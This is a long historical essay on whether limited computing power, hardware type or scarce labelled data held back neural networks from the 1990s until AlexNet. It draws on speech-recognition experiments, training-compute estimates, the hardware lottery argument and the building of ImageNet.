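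The team trained a network for every combination of four sizes, from 500 to 4,000 hidden units, and four training sets, from 9.25 to 74 hours of speech. Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000) write in *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* that they and other speech researchers had worried that such networks could not easily exploit large amounts of data. But the gains continued across the whole range when the network and the training set grew together, which encouraged the team to double both once more. *Broadcast News* (Ellis, 1998) gives the results of successive doublings, both for the network alone and for the network combined with a recurrent one, which takes its own earlier outputs as input.

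| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Training time | Word error rate, alone | Word error rate, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% | 26.8% |

Part of the improvement in the last row came from better training labels rather than size. The labels record which sound the speaker was making at each instant, and the team used each improved recognizer to correct them. One round of relabelling had lowered the 2,000-unit network's error from 39.4% to 38.6%, and the 8,000-unit network was trained on labels from further rounds. Ellis and Morgan also reported diminishing returns from doubling the largest systems.

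They also found that, for a given amount of training time, the best balance was about 25 training patterns per weight. Each pattern was a 16-millisecond frame, so a network with a million weights would need about 110 hours of speech. The 8,000-unit network had about 2.5 million weights and 32 million patterns, or 13 patterns per weight. By that rule it should have had nearly twice as much speech, but the team had already used all 142 hours in the official training set. Training the network in three weeks had also required special-purpose hardware. Compute and data were therefore running short at about the same time. Ellis (1999), in *An overview of Speech Recognition research at ICSI*, attributed most of the recent improvement to larger training sets.

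These experiments are good evidence that old-fashioned networks had not reached their performance limit by 1999, which both the strong and moderate forms of the thesis require. They are weaker evidence that compute mattered more than data, because the clearest gains came from increasing both together.

They also show why few people found this route attractive. *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* (Ellis, 1998) reports that in that year's official evaluation, the system built around networks from Berkeley and its European partners had word error rates of 21.7% and 20.0% on the two test sets. The five leading groups scored 13.8% to 15.7% on one and 12.4% to 14.2% on the other. Ellis observed that groups in this contest had concentrated on adaptation and normalization, which adjust a recognizer to differences between speakers and recordings.

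If each further doubling of network and data had cut the error by a tenth, about as much as in the table, the Berkeley team would have needed almost four more doublings to get from 20% to 13.5%. That would have meant about 1,900 hours of transcribed speech and, since doubling both quadruples the arithmetic, roughly 170 times as much computation. If computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, as Schmidhuber estimates, the same budget would have paid for this after about eleven years. This rough estimate is optimistic because returns were diminishing, and the leading groups would have kept improving in the meantime. A speech researcher in 1998 could therefore believe that bigger networks would eventually give the best results and still sensibly work on something else.

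### Did more layers help?

All of the speech networks in the table had a single hidden layer. The team used its additional computing power to widen that layer, whereas the networks that succeeded after 2012 were deep. Stopping at one layer was defensible because mathematicians had proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any function if the layer is large enough. The proof does not establish how large the layer has to be, or whether training will find the right weights.

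Experiments of the period gave mixed results on whether a second hidden layer helped. In the early 1990s, De Villiers and Barnard found that networks with two hidden layers did no better than networks with one. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had earlier seen a slight benefit when they compared a network with two layers of 80 hidden units to one with a single layer of 120, which has about the same number of weights. The two were about equally accurate on the training words, but without further training the deeper network got 80% of the sounds in the full dictionary right, against 77% for the shallower one.

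LeCun and colleagues found a much larger benefit from a second hidden layer on MNIST. A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 300 units misread 4.7% of the test digits. Widening that layer to 1,000 units lowered the error only to 4.5%, but adding a second layer of 100 units to the original network lowered it to 3.05%, with only slightly more weights. On this task, a faster computer would have helped little if researchers had used it only to widen the network.

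LeNet-5 had seven layers and trained without trouble, so deep networks could be trained in the 1990s. But its convolutional layers had few weights and few connections per unit. Its designers also rescaled the pixels to a mean of about zero and chose target values that kept the last hidden layer away from the flat ends of its activation curve, because they knew that saturated units slow training. Researchers who stacked fully connected layers ran into the vanishing gradient more often, and their negative results made extra layers look useless in general.

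### Support vector machines

Many researchers who gave up neural networks moved to support vector machines (SVMs). In its basic form, an SVM separates two classes of examples with the flat boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples on either side. If each example is a list of numbers x with a label y of +1 or −1, training means finding weights w and a constant b that make |w|² as small as possible while keeping y(w·x + b) at least 1 for every training example. The gap between the two classes is 2/|w|, so the smallest weights give the widest gap.

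Training an SVM is a convex problem. The quantity to minimize is shaped like a bowl, and the conditions only cut the space of allowed weights along flat planes, so there is one lowest point and no other valley to get stuck in. Researchers who train an SVM on the same data with the same settings therefore get the same boundary. Training a neural network from different random weights produces different networks, and researchers can't prove that a much better one doesn't exist.

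A flat boundary is too simple for handwriting, but the program can produce a curved one by working with products of pixels instead of single pixels. An image of 20 by 20 pixels has 80,200 products of two pixels and over a billion products of four, far too many to list. Bernhard Boser, who had worked on the 1989 digit readers, and his colleagues realized that the program can compare two images without listing the products. For images of two pixels, (x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² equals x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂², which compares all the products of two pixels in image x with those in image z. The program only has to multiply the two images pixel by pixel, add up the results, and square the sum. For products of four pixels, it raises the sum to the fourth power. To classify a new image, the SVM compares it in this way with some of the training images, called the support vectors, and takes a weighted sum of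 the results.

On MNIST, SVMs did about as well as the best networks. LeCun and colleagues report error rates of 1.4% for an ordinary SVM, 1.1% for another version, and 0.8% for a modified one, the same as for LeNet-5 trained with distorted images. The best result, 0.7%, came from a combination of three LeNet-4 networks, the second and third trained largely on digits that were difficult for the earlier ones. LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty of these figures at about 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the gap between the best network and the best SVM.

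SVMs beat ordinary neural networks much more clearly. LeNet-5 has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. An SVM has no such assumption, and LeCun and colleagues pointed out that it would do just as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way. A fully connected network also lacks this assumption, and the best of these still misread 2.45% of the digits when trained on the original images and distorted copies. Straightening slanted digits first brought a fully connected network down to 1.6%, but this again uses knowledge about handwriting. So for problems without spatial structure that could be built into a network, an SVM was the better tool in 1998.

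SVMs became more popular than neural networks even though they took more computation to run. An ordinary SVM needed about 14 million multiply-and-add steps to read one digit, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet-5, and a compressed version with an error of 1.1% still needed about 60% more than LeNet-5. If users had been concerned mainly about computing power, they would have had a reason to stay with convolutional networks.

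### The decline

By the 2000s, people joked that having "neural networks" in a paper's title predicted its rejection by NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A computer-vision researcher who had been one of the sceptics reported the joke in an introduction to the AlexNet paper in Communications of the ACM. It is consistent with Hinton's story of LeCun's rejected paper. The journalist behind Understanding AI, who took a computer science course at Princeton in 2008, came away from its lecture on neural networks thinking that they had become a backwater.

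Part of the objection was theoretical. LeCun and colleagues conceded in 1998 that nobody could explain why networks didn't get stuck in poor local minima, or why networks with so many weights did so well on new examples. For SVMs, theory answered both questions. The first of two bets Jackel and Vapnik made in 1995 was on whether anyone would have a comparable theory of large neural networks by 2000. When Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in 2012, researchers still asked what guarantee there was that gradient descent would find good minima, as the introduction in Communications of the ACM recalls. Faster computers could not supply a theory, but they eventually helped produce results good enough for people to accept networks without one.

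Computing power more directly limited what researchers could attempt after digits. Understanding AI reports that attempts to apply neural networks to larger and more complex images went badly. A 256-by-256-pixel image has 64 times as many pixels as LeNet-5's input, and the computation in a convolutional layer grows in proportion to the number of pixels. At that rate, LeNet-5's two or three days of training would become four to six months, even without the extra units that photographs require. The vision datasets of the time were also too small to train such a network, so a faster machine would have removed only one of the two obstacles.

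The digit benchmark left little room to show the benefits of scale. LeNet-5 got 82 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, and some of those were ambiguous even to people. A network a hundred times larger could have improved on this by a fraction of a percentage point at most. With accuracy nearly equal on the tasks that everyone had the computing power to run, researchers had good reason to prefer the method with the better theory. Limited computing power probably contributed to the decline mainly in this indirect way, by restricting networks to problems where they could not clearly outperform other methods.

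The shortage of shared software had little to do with hardware. Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote their own simulator in C, Morgan and Bourlard used code written at their institute, and the Bell Labs team built its own simulator, SN, in Lisp. The published description of the Bell Labs work lacked details that an outsider would need to repeat it. When Karpathy tried, he had to guess how the team had chosen the starting weights, and he found that they had connected two of the layers by "a scheme that will not be discussed here". An SVM is much easier to copy, because once the settings are fixed, its training problem has a single solution that any correct program will find.

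According to Communications of the ACM, the few researchers who kept working on neural networks, among them Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Schmidhuber, put much of their effort into learning without labels, which brought little success on the benchmarks that other researchers cared about. Because they chose this method instead of simply making LeNet bigger, fewer people were left to notice when computers and datasets had become large enough for the older approach.

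SVMs still led at the first large test on photographs. According to Understanding AI, an SVM won the first ImageNet contest in 2010, with results only slightly better than existing work. Another SVM won in 2011 but barely improved on the first, and Fei-Fei Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too difficult for most algorithms.

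## How much computing power the networks used, and how much existed

Bell Labs trained its 1989 and 1998 digit-recognition networks for about the same number of days but on very different computers, so training time is a poor measure of computing power. Researchers who compare networks across decades instead estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

### Counting the operations

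Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps the largest public database of such estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its staff work them out when a paper doesn't give the figure. In a forward pass, each connection needs one multiplication and one addition, so one example costs two FLOP per connection. The forward and backward passes together cost about three times as much as the forward pass alone. This gives

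training compute ≈ connections × 2 × 3 × examples × passes through the examples.

The factor is three because the backward pass needs two calculations, each as large as the forward pass. One finds the gradient of every weight, and the other carries the error signal down to the layer below. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so its backward pass takes only as much computation as its forward pass, as Epoch AI notes. This matters for small convolutional networks such as the Bell Labs network with 2,578 weights, where the first layer had 61% of the connections. The true factor there was about 2.4, so the formula gives an answer about a quarter too high.

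For the 1989 zip-code network, Karpathy counted about 64,000 multiply-adds per image and 167,693 presentations of an image during training. Each presentation therefore took 64,000 × 2 × 3 = 384,000 FLOP, and the whole run took about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The run lasted three days, or 259,200 seconds, so the Sun workstation averaged about 250,000 FLOP per second.

Le Cun and colleagues trained their next network, which had 98,442 connections, with 30 passes through 9,840 images. This took about three days on a newer Sun, the SPARCstation 1. The same method gives a total of 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or about 670,000 FLOP a second. NETtalk's VAX processed two letters a second with 10,000 weights, which is about 120,000 FLOP a second.

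These estimates can be badly wrong. Epoch AI considers its most reliable figures accurate to within a factor of three and its next grade to within a factor of ten. For the zip-code network, Epoch AI's database lists 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP, which is 23 times the count from Karpathy's figures. The lower number is more likely to be right, because the higher one would mean that the workstation sustained 5.8 million FLOP per second, almost nine times the rate of the newer SPARCstation on a similar network.

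### From NETtalk to AlexNet

The table gives Epoch AI's current estimates, along with the lower figure for the zip-code network. LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network from Munich. The language model of 2000, from the University of Montreal, learned to predict the next word of a text.

| Network | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | AlexNet used this many times more |
|---|---|---|---|
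| NETtalk | 1987 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 17 million |
| Bell Labs zip-code network | 1989 | 1.5 × 10¹² (or 6.4 × 10¹⁰) | 310,000 (or 7 million) |
| Bell Labs, second digit network | 1989 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 million |
| LSTM | 1997 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 15,000 |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 170,000 |
| Montreal language model | 2000 | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | 75 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |

The estimate of AlexNet's training compute is well supported. The layer sizes in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* add up to about 724 million multiply-adds per image, and the team went through 1.2 million images roughly 90 times. Multiplying these numbers together, then by six to count both operations in each multiply-add and include the backward pass, gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

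LeNet-5, the network usually compared with AlexNet, used far less computing power than researchers of the late 1990s had available. The largest Berkeley speech network had about 2.5 million weights and was trained on 32 million patterns. A single pass through those patterns took about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 170 times as much as all of LeNet-5's training. With several passes, the total would have been a few times 10¹⁵. A well-equipped laboratory in 1999 was therefore within a factor of a few hundred of AlexNet's training compute, though it was working on speech with a network that had only one hidden layer.

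Training AlexNet took 170,000 times as much computation as training LeNet-5. AlexNet trained for about twice as long, so its computation ran roughly 76,000 times as fast. On Schmidhuber's estimate of how fast computing became cheaper, a fixed budget would have bought about 600 times as much computing power by 2012. Higher spending can't account for the rest, since AlexNet's two graphics cards cost only a few hundred dollars each.

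Most of the remaining difference came from the type of chip and the quality of the code. LeNet-5 trained on one general-purpose processor at about 13 million FLOP per second. AlexNet trained on two GPUs, each with hundreds of arithmetic units working at once, and Krizhevsky's program kept them busy enough to reach almost a third of the GPUs' theoretical peak. Some of the credit given to "faster computers" for the revival therefore belongs to very good programming.

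### The trend before and after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted exponential trends to estimates of training compute for 123 notable systems published between 1952 and 2022. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, with a plausible range of 17 to 29 months. From 2010 it doubled about every six months, excluding a group of exceptionally large systems that companies began to build in late 2015.

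The earlier rate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This suggests that researchers spent roughly the same amount on a training run from one decade to the next, and that the growth came from better hardware. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and attributes most of that growth to higher spending.

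Sevilla and colleagues found that compute began to grow faster around 2010, with no noticeable jump, and their results barely change if the new era starts in 2012. The compute-bottleneck thesis doesn't require a jump, because steady growth can carry a field past a threshold. But the faster growth is poor evidence for the thesis, because companies and universities bought more hardware partly in response to neural networks' early successes. AlexNet itself used more than ten times as much compute as the new trend predicts for September 2012.

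The early part of the trend also rests on only 19 systems spread over 58 years. The collection favours academic papers and well-known results, and it counts only the final training run, because papers seldom report how many trial runs came before it. That omission matters for Moravec's version of the thesis, in which fast machines help mainly by letting researchers try more things, because the data do not show whether a laboratory had enough computing power for one large run or for fifty.

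### Could anyone have trained AlexNet earlier?

One way to estimate how much computing power researchers could have used, as opposed to how much they did use, is to calculate how long earlier machines would have taken to perform the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP used to train AlexNet. In the table below, workstation and GPU speeds come from actual training runs, while supercomputer speeds come from Linpack, a standard test in which the machine solves a large system of linear equations.

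| Machine | Year | FLOP per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260 workstation | 1989 | 250,000 | 60,000 years |
| SPARCstation 1 workstation | 1989 | 670,000 | 22,000 years |
| Cray Y-MP supercomputer | 1989 | 2 billion | 7 years |
| Connection Machine CM-5 | 1993 | 60 billion | 3 months |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 1.07 trillion | 5 days |
| Two GTX 580 graphics cards | 2012 | 1 trillion | 5 to 6 days |

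In 1989, the computing power needed to train AlexNet was not practically available. Training it in a year would have taken 22,000 SPARCstation 1 workstations, which cost about $9,000 each without a disk, or about $200 million in total. Nobody knew how to make that many workstations train one network together. AlexNet's weights alone fill 240 megabytes, several times the memory one of these workstations could hold.

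Far more computing power was available by 1997. The fastest computer in the world, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, had almost exactly the same measured speed as AlexNet's two graphics cards sustained fifteen years later. It cost roughly $50 million. Spread over a five-year working life, that comes to about $140,000 for five days of use, excluding electricity and staff. This is a large sum for one experiment, but a government research programme could easily have afforded it.

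This price is too low, because a training program would not have run as fast as Linpack. ASCI Red had over 7,000 processors, and each ran Linpack at about 147 million FLOP per second. LeNet-5's program ran at about 13 million FLOP per second on a processor with the same clock speed. At that efficiency, AlexNet would have occupied the whole machine for about eight weeks and cost around $1.5 million. Even this estimate is right only if the programmers of 1997 knew to use ReLUs, which made networks like AlexNet train several times faster than saturating units did. A project also needs more than one run, and a hundred experimental runs at $1.5 million each would have cost three times as much as the computer.

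The US government had bought ASCI Red to simulate nuclear weapons. For most of the 1990s, enough compute to train AlexNet either did not exist or belonged to a few institutions that had other uses for it. Someone would have had to persuade one of them to spend millions of dollars on a method that most of the field thought others had overtaken.

The case is harder to make for the years just before 2012. Epoch AI's database includes a language model that Google published in June 2007, trained on 1,500 processors with about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, three times AlexNet's total. The model was not a neural network. It estimated the probability of the next word by counting how often sequences of words occurred in a large collection of text. Google therefore had enough compute to train AlexNet five years before AlexNet appeared.

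Cheap parallel hardware also existed before 2012. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2005 paper that proposed using GPUs for machine learning and a 2006 paper that described training convolutional networks on them. But the GPUs of 2006 were much slower than the GTX 580, the card used to train AlexNet. The GTX 580 went on sale in late 2010, and AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest within two years of its release. The moderate form of the thesis predicts this kind of timing, but the first ImageNet contest also took place in 2010 and would explain the date equally well.

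### Machines built for neural networks

Some researchers of the period built special hardware for neural networks instead of waiting for ordinary computers to improve. An article by Reetuparna Das for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, lists more than a dozen "neurochips" and neural computers that companies and universities designed in the late 1980s and 1990s. Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips and Texas Instruments all built them. Each chip in the CNAPS machine, from the American company Adaptive Solutions, had 64 small processors that all carried out the same instruction on different numbers. MANTRA I, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, had a grid of up to 40 by 40 processors, which used numbers and passed them to their neighbours in a fixed rhythm. Das points out that present-day AI chips use the same kind of grid.

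Many of these machines were better at running a trained network than at training one. Analog chips, such as Intel's ETANN, represented numbers as electrical quantities instead of digits, which made them fast but imprecise. Training adds up a very large number of tiny changes to the weights, and an imprecise chip loses the ones too small for it to represent. Bell Labs designed a partly analog chip, ANNA, that could read about 1,000 characters a second with a network trained on an ordinary computer.

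Even in 1989, Bell Labs had faster hardware than it used for training. It ran the trained network on a digital signal processor, a chip designed for sound and similar signals, which performed about 6 million FLOP per second in practice. The SPARCstation, on which training took three days, ran at about a ninth of that speed.

Nelson Morgan's group in Berkeley used chips of this type to build the Ring Array Processor, a machine for training speech recognizers, which they described in papers from 1990 to 1992. It connected up to 40 digital signal processors in a ring. Each processor held part of the network's weights and passed its results around the ring. At its peak, the machine updated about 100 million weights per second, or around 600 million FLOP per second, nearly a thousand times the speed of Bell Labs' SPARCstation. A later Berkeley machine, built around a chip called T0 that processed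 many numbers with each instruction, trained the broadcast-news networks of 1998 and 1999.

The Connection Machine, built by the Massachusetts company Thinking Machines, was a more general parallel computer with up to 65,536 very simple processors. In 1987 Guy Blelloch and NETtalk's co-author, Charles Rosenberg, programmed it to train that network. They reported that it ran roughly 500 times as fast as a VAX, enough to cut a few days of training to about ten minutes.

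These machines are some evidence against the strong form of the thesis, which holds that only compute was missing. For about a decade, a few groups had hundreds of times more computing power than their colleagues, so they should have pulled well ahead if the thesis were true. Yet the Berkeley group, for example, still finished behind the leading speech systems in 1998. But nobody ran the experiment that would really have tested the thesis, which was to train a deep convolutional network on a large set of photographs with hundreds of times LeNet-5's compute.

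Special hardware also had a commercial problem. A neurochip took years to design and sold in small numbers, while ordinary processors roughly doubled in speed every two years. A chip designed to be ten times faster than the workstations of the day might have lost most of its lead by the time a customer had written software for it. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994. GPUs avoided this problem because video game players paid for their development.

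### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, built a general argument on this history in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of a good idea that lost for decades. Training them consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which a machine can do in parallel, but the standard processors of the 1980s and 1990s executed instructions largely one at a time. The ideas were in place by the end of the 1980s, but in her account they did not succeed until researchers adopted graphics processors, which were designed for games.

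In one of her illustrations, from 2012, Google researchers trained a network on 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats and other things in frames from YouTube videos. Within a year, another team had done comparable work with a few GPUs. Epoch AI puts the training compute of the Google network at 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, slightly more than AlexNet's. Two students with graphics cards could thus do about as much arithmetic as a large company's data centre. But compute was not all that mattered. Google's network learned from unlabelled images, and it was AlexNet, trained with somewhat less compute but on over a million labelled photographs, that changed researchers' minds.

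In Hooker's version of the thesis, the type of hardware matters as much as the amount of compute, and nothing guaranteed that the right type would come along. The usual version treats compute as a single quantity that rises over time, so neural networks only had to wait for enough of it. If video games had not created a market for parallel chips, AlexNet might have come years later even with Moore's law unchanged. The speeds of LeNet-5's processor and AlexNet's graphics cards fit her account well, because they differ by a factor of 76,000 and general progress explains a factor of only about 600.

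One objection to Hooker's hardware lottery argument is that parallel hardware for neural networks did exist in the 1990s. Hooker can reply that these machines were expensive and hard to program, and that few researchers ever had access to one. Access in only three or four laboratories would not be enough to change a field.

Support vector machines, which replaced neural networks, needed even more arithmetic to read a digit. Researchers preferred them largely for their theory and ease of use, which a different chip would not have changed. Limited hardware therefore explains why neural networks could not reach their full potential in the 1990s much better than it explains why support vector machines replaced them.

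Her argument also makes the success of neural networks weaker evidence of their merits. If methods win because they suit the available chips, some other neglected approach might have done as well with chips designed for it. The history would then support the claim that hardware limits progress, but it would not show that the researchers of 1990 had found the best ideas.

### What a modern model would have cost

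Two recent calculations address the same question for far larger networks. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) estimates the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, roughly the size of a current leading model's, at three dates. On ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1946, the run would have cost about $9 billion trillion in today's money, some 70 million times the world's annual economic output. It would have cost about $12 billion on Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012, and costs about $105 million on rented chips in 2026.

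From these prices, MIT FutureTech concludes that hardware efficiency, the amount of computing a dollar buys, was the main constraint on AI for 70 years. Part of the supporting arithmetic is wrong. The essay puts the fall in cost from 1946 to 2012 at 719 trillion-fold, but its own prices imply a little over 700 billion-fold. It also says hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment over that period, but the ratio is less than two with the correct figure.

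The conclusion still holds after the correction, but for a reason the essay doesn't give. The essay assumes that investment grew 1.5 times a year, which is almost exactly the rate at which Sevilla and colleagues found that total training compute grew before 2010. Total compute already reflects the falling price of hardware. If cheaper hardware can account for all of that growth, spending per run hardly needed to rise, and better chips did determine how fast training compute grew.

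But prices can only show that compute was necessary. MIT FutureTech leaves algorithms and data out of its calculation, so it assumes that someone in 1946 or 2012 would have known how to use 10²⁶ FLOP. It argues separately that many of the basic ideas date from the 1950s and 1960s, and that researchers would have found the rest sooner with better machines. In its view, early successes would have shown which directions were promising and attracted people and money. This argument is the moderate form of the thesis. The essay's best evidence for it is a 1990 remark by Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr that most researchers simulated their networks on serial computers, whose limited speed kept the networks "relatively small".

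Epoch AI estimated how large a training run would have been possible in 2012 with AlexNet's type of graphics card and an unlimited budget. Very large runs are difficult because the cards must keep exchanging results, and beyond a certain number of cards, they are idle most of the time while results are transferred. Epoch AI simulated dividing the work by training example, by layer, and by splitting the calculations within each layer, all at once. In the simulation, 16 million cards could have completed 10²⁶ FLOP in three months while staying above 80% of their achievable speed. At about $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion.

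This is about five times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. The simulation relies on guesses for some of the communication delays, and the price leaves out the network, the buildings and the power supply. At roughly 240 watts each, the cards would have drawn nearly 4 gigawatts, about as much as four large nuclear reactors produce. Engineers had also not yet developed the methods that the programmers would have needed to divide up the work.

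The hardware of 2012 could have supported a training run 200 million times larger than AlexNet's, but before AlexNet won, there was little evidence to persuade anyone to pay for one.

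## Scarce labelled data as a rival explanation

A shortage of labelled data may have held neural networks back more than slow processors did. Krizhevsky and colleagues came close to this view in the 2017 epilogue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, where they called Fei-Fei Li's dataset the "essential missing ingredient". Li and Deng's slides on the history of ImageNet, *Where have we been?*, quote the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross, who suggested in 2016 that datasets, rather than algorithms, might be the key limit on human-level AI. If datasets were also the key limit on the networks of the 1990s, much faster computers would have helped little, and both the strong and the moderate form of the compute-bottleneck thesis fail.

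### From 7,291 digits to 1.2 million photographs

The table gives the sizes of some well-known collections of labelled images. The counts for the digits and the ImageNet contest include only training images.

| Collection | Year | Labelled images | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs zip-code digits | 1989 | 7,291 | 10 |
| MNIST digits | 1998 | 60,000 | 10 |
| Caltech-101 photographs | 2004 | 9,000 | 101 |
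| NORB photographs of toys | 2004 | Tens of thousands | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 thumbnails | 2009 | 60,000 | 10 |
| PASCAL VOC photographs | 2010 | 19,737 | 20 |
| ImageNet contest photographs | 2010 | 1.2 million | 1,000 |

The shortage of labelled photographs was worse than the totals suggest. Researchers commonly trained on 15 to 30 images per category in Caltech-101 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). That is about 3,000 images at most, fewer than half as many as Bell Labs had used in 1989. Larger collections had other drawbacks. Tiny Images held 80 million thumbnails from web searches, but nobody had checked the labels. Lotus Hill offered detailed annotations of over 600,000 images and video frames, but only to paying customers.

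AlexNet was trained on 20 times as many images as LeNet-5, with 170,000 times as much compute. The larger increase in compute doesn't show that compute mattered more, because one more labelled photograph is much harder to obtain than one more multiplication is to perform.

### How Li's team built ImageNet

Li had made Caltech-101 as a doctoral student by running image searches and checking the results herself over a few months. At Princeton in 2007, she set out to do the same for most of the concrete nouns in English. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Another Princeton group had begun it in 1985, according to KubeDojo's *Data Becomes Infrastructure*.

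The team first thought of hiring students, then of having a program choose the pictures. Li and Deng rejected the second plan because a dataset made by a machine can only match the best algorithms of its time. They eventually paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, describe the procedure:

1. A program sent the synonyms for each category to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team added broader terms ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidates per category, although only about one search result in ten was usually correct.
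2. Workers saw a set of candidates next to a definition and marked the pictures that fitted it. Several people judged each picture independently.
3. At least ten people voted on a sample from each category, and a program used their votes to work out how much agreement the other pictures needed. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture really showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat.

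Other people checked 80 of the finished categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correct. Once the procedure worked, ImageNet grew quickly. History of Data Science's *ImageNet a pioneering vision for computers* reports that it had no images in July 2008, three million by December, and more than 11 million by April 2010. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part.

Few colleagues encouraged the project. Understanding AI reports that a mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", and that the finished dataset got only a poster at the main computer-vision conference in 2009. Li later said that before ImageNet, people "did not believe in data". Labelled photographs were therefore scarce partly because few people thought they needed more.

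### Could anyone have built it in 1995?

In their slides, Li and Deng estimated how long labelling would take by assuming 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each, three people to judge every picture, and two pictures a second. The total is 600 million seconds, or 19 years for one person working day and night. Turing Post reports that Li planned to pay students $10 an hour, so the work would have cost about $1.7 million. Labelling only the 1,000 categories used in the contest would have cost about $42,000, or $420,000 at five seconds per picture. A well-funded laboratory could have paid for that in 1995.

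Finding the photographs would have been harder. In 1995 the web had roughly 20,000 sites, few people owned a digital camera, and Google did not exist. By 2009, Flickr alone held more than 3 billion photographs, according to Deng and colleagues. A team in 1995 would probably have had to scan prints from picture agencies. At a dollar per print, which is only a guess, 1.2 million photographs would have cost $1.2 million, close to the $1.5 million estimated in the previous section for training AlexNet once on the supercomputer ASCI Red. Understanding AI says that collecting the images before Google and Mechanical Turk would have been "hugely expensive". That is true for a university laboratory, but a government programme could have afforded it.

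Labelled data and compute also became cheap at almost the same time. Amazon announced Mechanical Turk in November 2005, and a year later Nvidia announced CUDA, the software that let programmers use its GPUs for general computation. The date of the revival therefore fits both explanations about equally well.

### Why a large network needs many examples

Researchers with a fixed set of examples can spend extra compute on more training passes or a larger network. Both make the network fit its training labels more closely, but beyond a certain point this stops improving accuracy on new images, because the labels contain too little information to determine all the weights.

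Krizhevsky and colleagues estimated how much information each training label gave AlexNet. Picking one category out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no answers, so each label supplies about ten bits. The 1.2 million labels together supply about 12 million bits for 60 million weights, or a fifth of a bit per weight. Many different settings of the weights therefore fit the training labels equally well but classify new photographs differently.

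By the same count, the older networks had much more label information per weight. A digit label is worth 3.3 bits, so the 1989 zip-code network had 2.5 bits per weight and LeNet-5 had 3.3. AlexNet's builders made up for the shortage with dropout and by altering their images. They cut patches of 224 by 224 pixels from images of 256 by 256 and added mirror images, which gave up to 2,048 versions of each photograph. Without these versions, they wrote, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks. Their GPUs could run a network of AlexNet's size, but they also needed dropout and the altered images to make good use of it.

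However, other results in the same paper show that data was not the only limit in 2012. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%. Averaging the answers of five such networks lowered this to 16.4%, using five times the compute and no new images. Training one network on all 15 million ImageNet pictures before the contest images lowered it to 16.6%. Five times the compute therefore helped about as much as twelve times the images, although the comparison isn't clean, because the network trained on more images also had an extra layer and took more computation to train.

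The later history of the contest is also evidence that data was not the only limit. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017. Every group trained on the same data, so the support vector machine that won in 2010 had as many labelled photographs as AlexNet had in 2012. The large dataset may have been necessary, but the error rate did not fall sharply until the third contest.

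### Experiments that change the amount of data

A direct way to measure the value of data is to keep the learning method fixed and add examples. Banko and Brill (2001) did this in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, while trying to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. The task was to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Nobody had to label the examples by hand, because well-edited text already contains the right word. Other researchers were still training on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions of words were available online.

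Banko and Brill trained four simple programs, including a perceptron (a network without hidden layers), on up to a billion words. Every tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount, with no sign of levelling off. Going from a million words to a billion cut the error in choosing between "then" and "than" from 3.8% to 1.2%. For "among" and "between", it fell from 18% to 10%. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers spend less effort comparing methods on small collections and more on enlarging the collections. Old methods had been doing worse than they could have, mostly because of researchers' habits, since both the text and computers able to process it existed.

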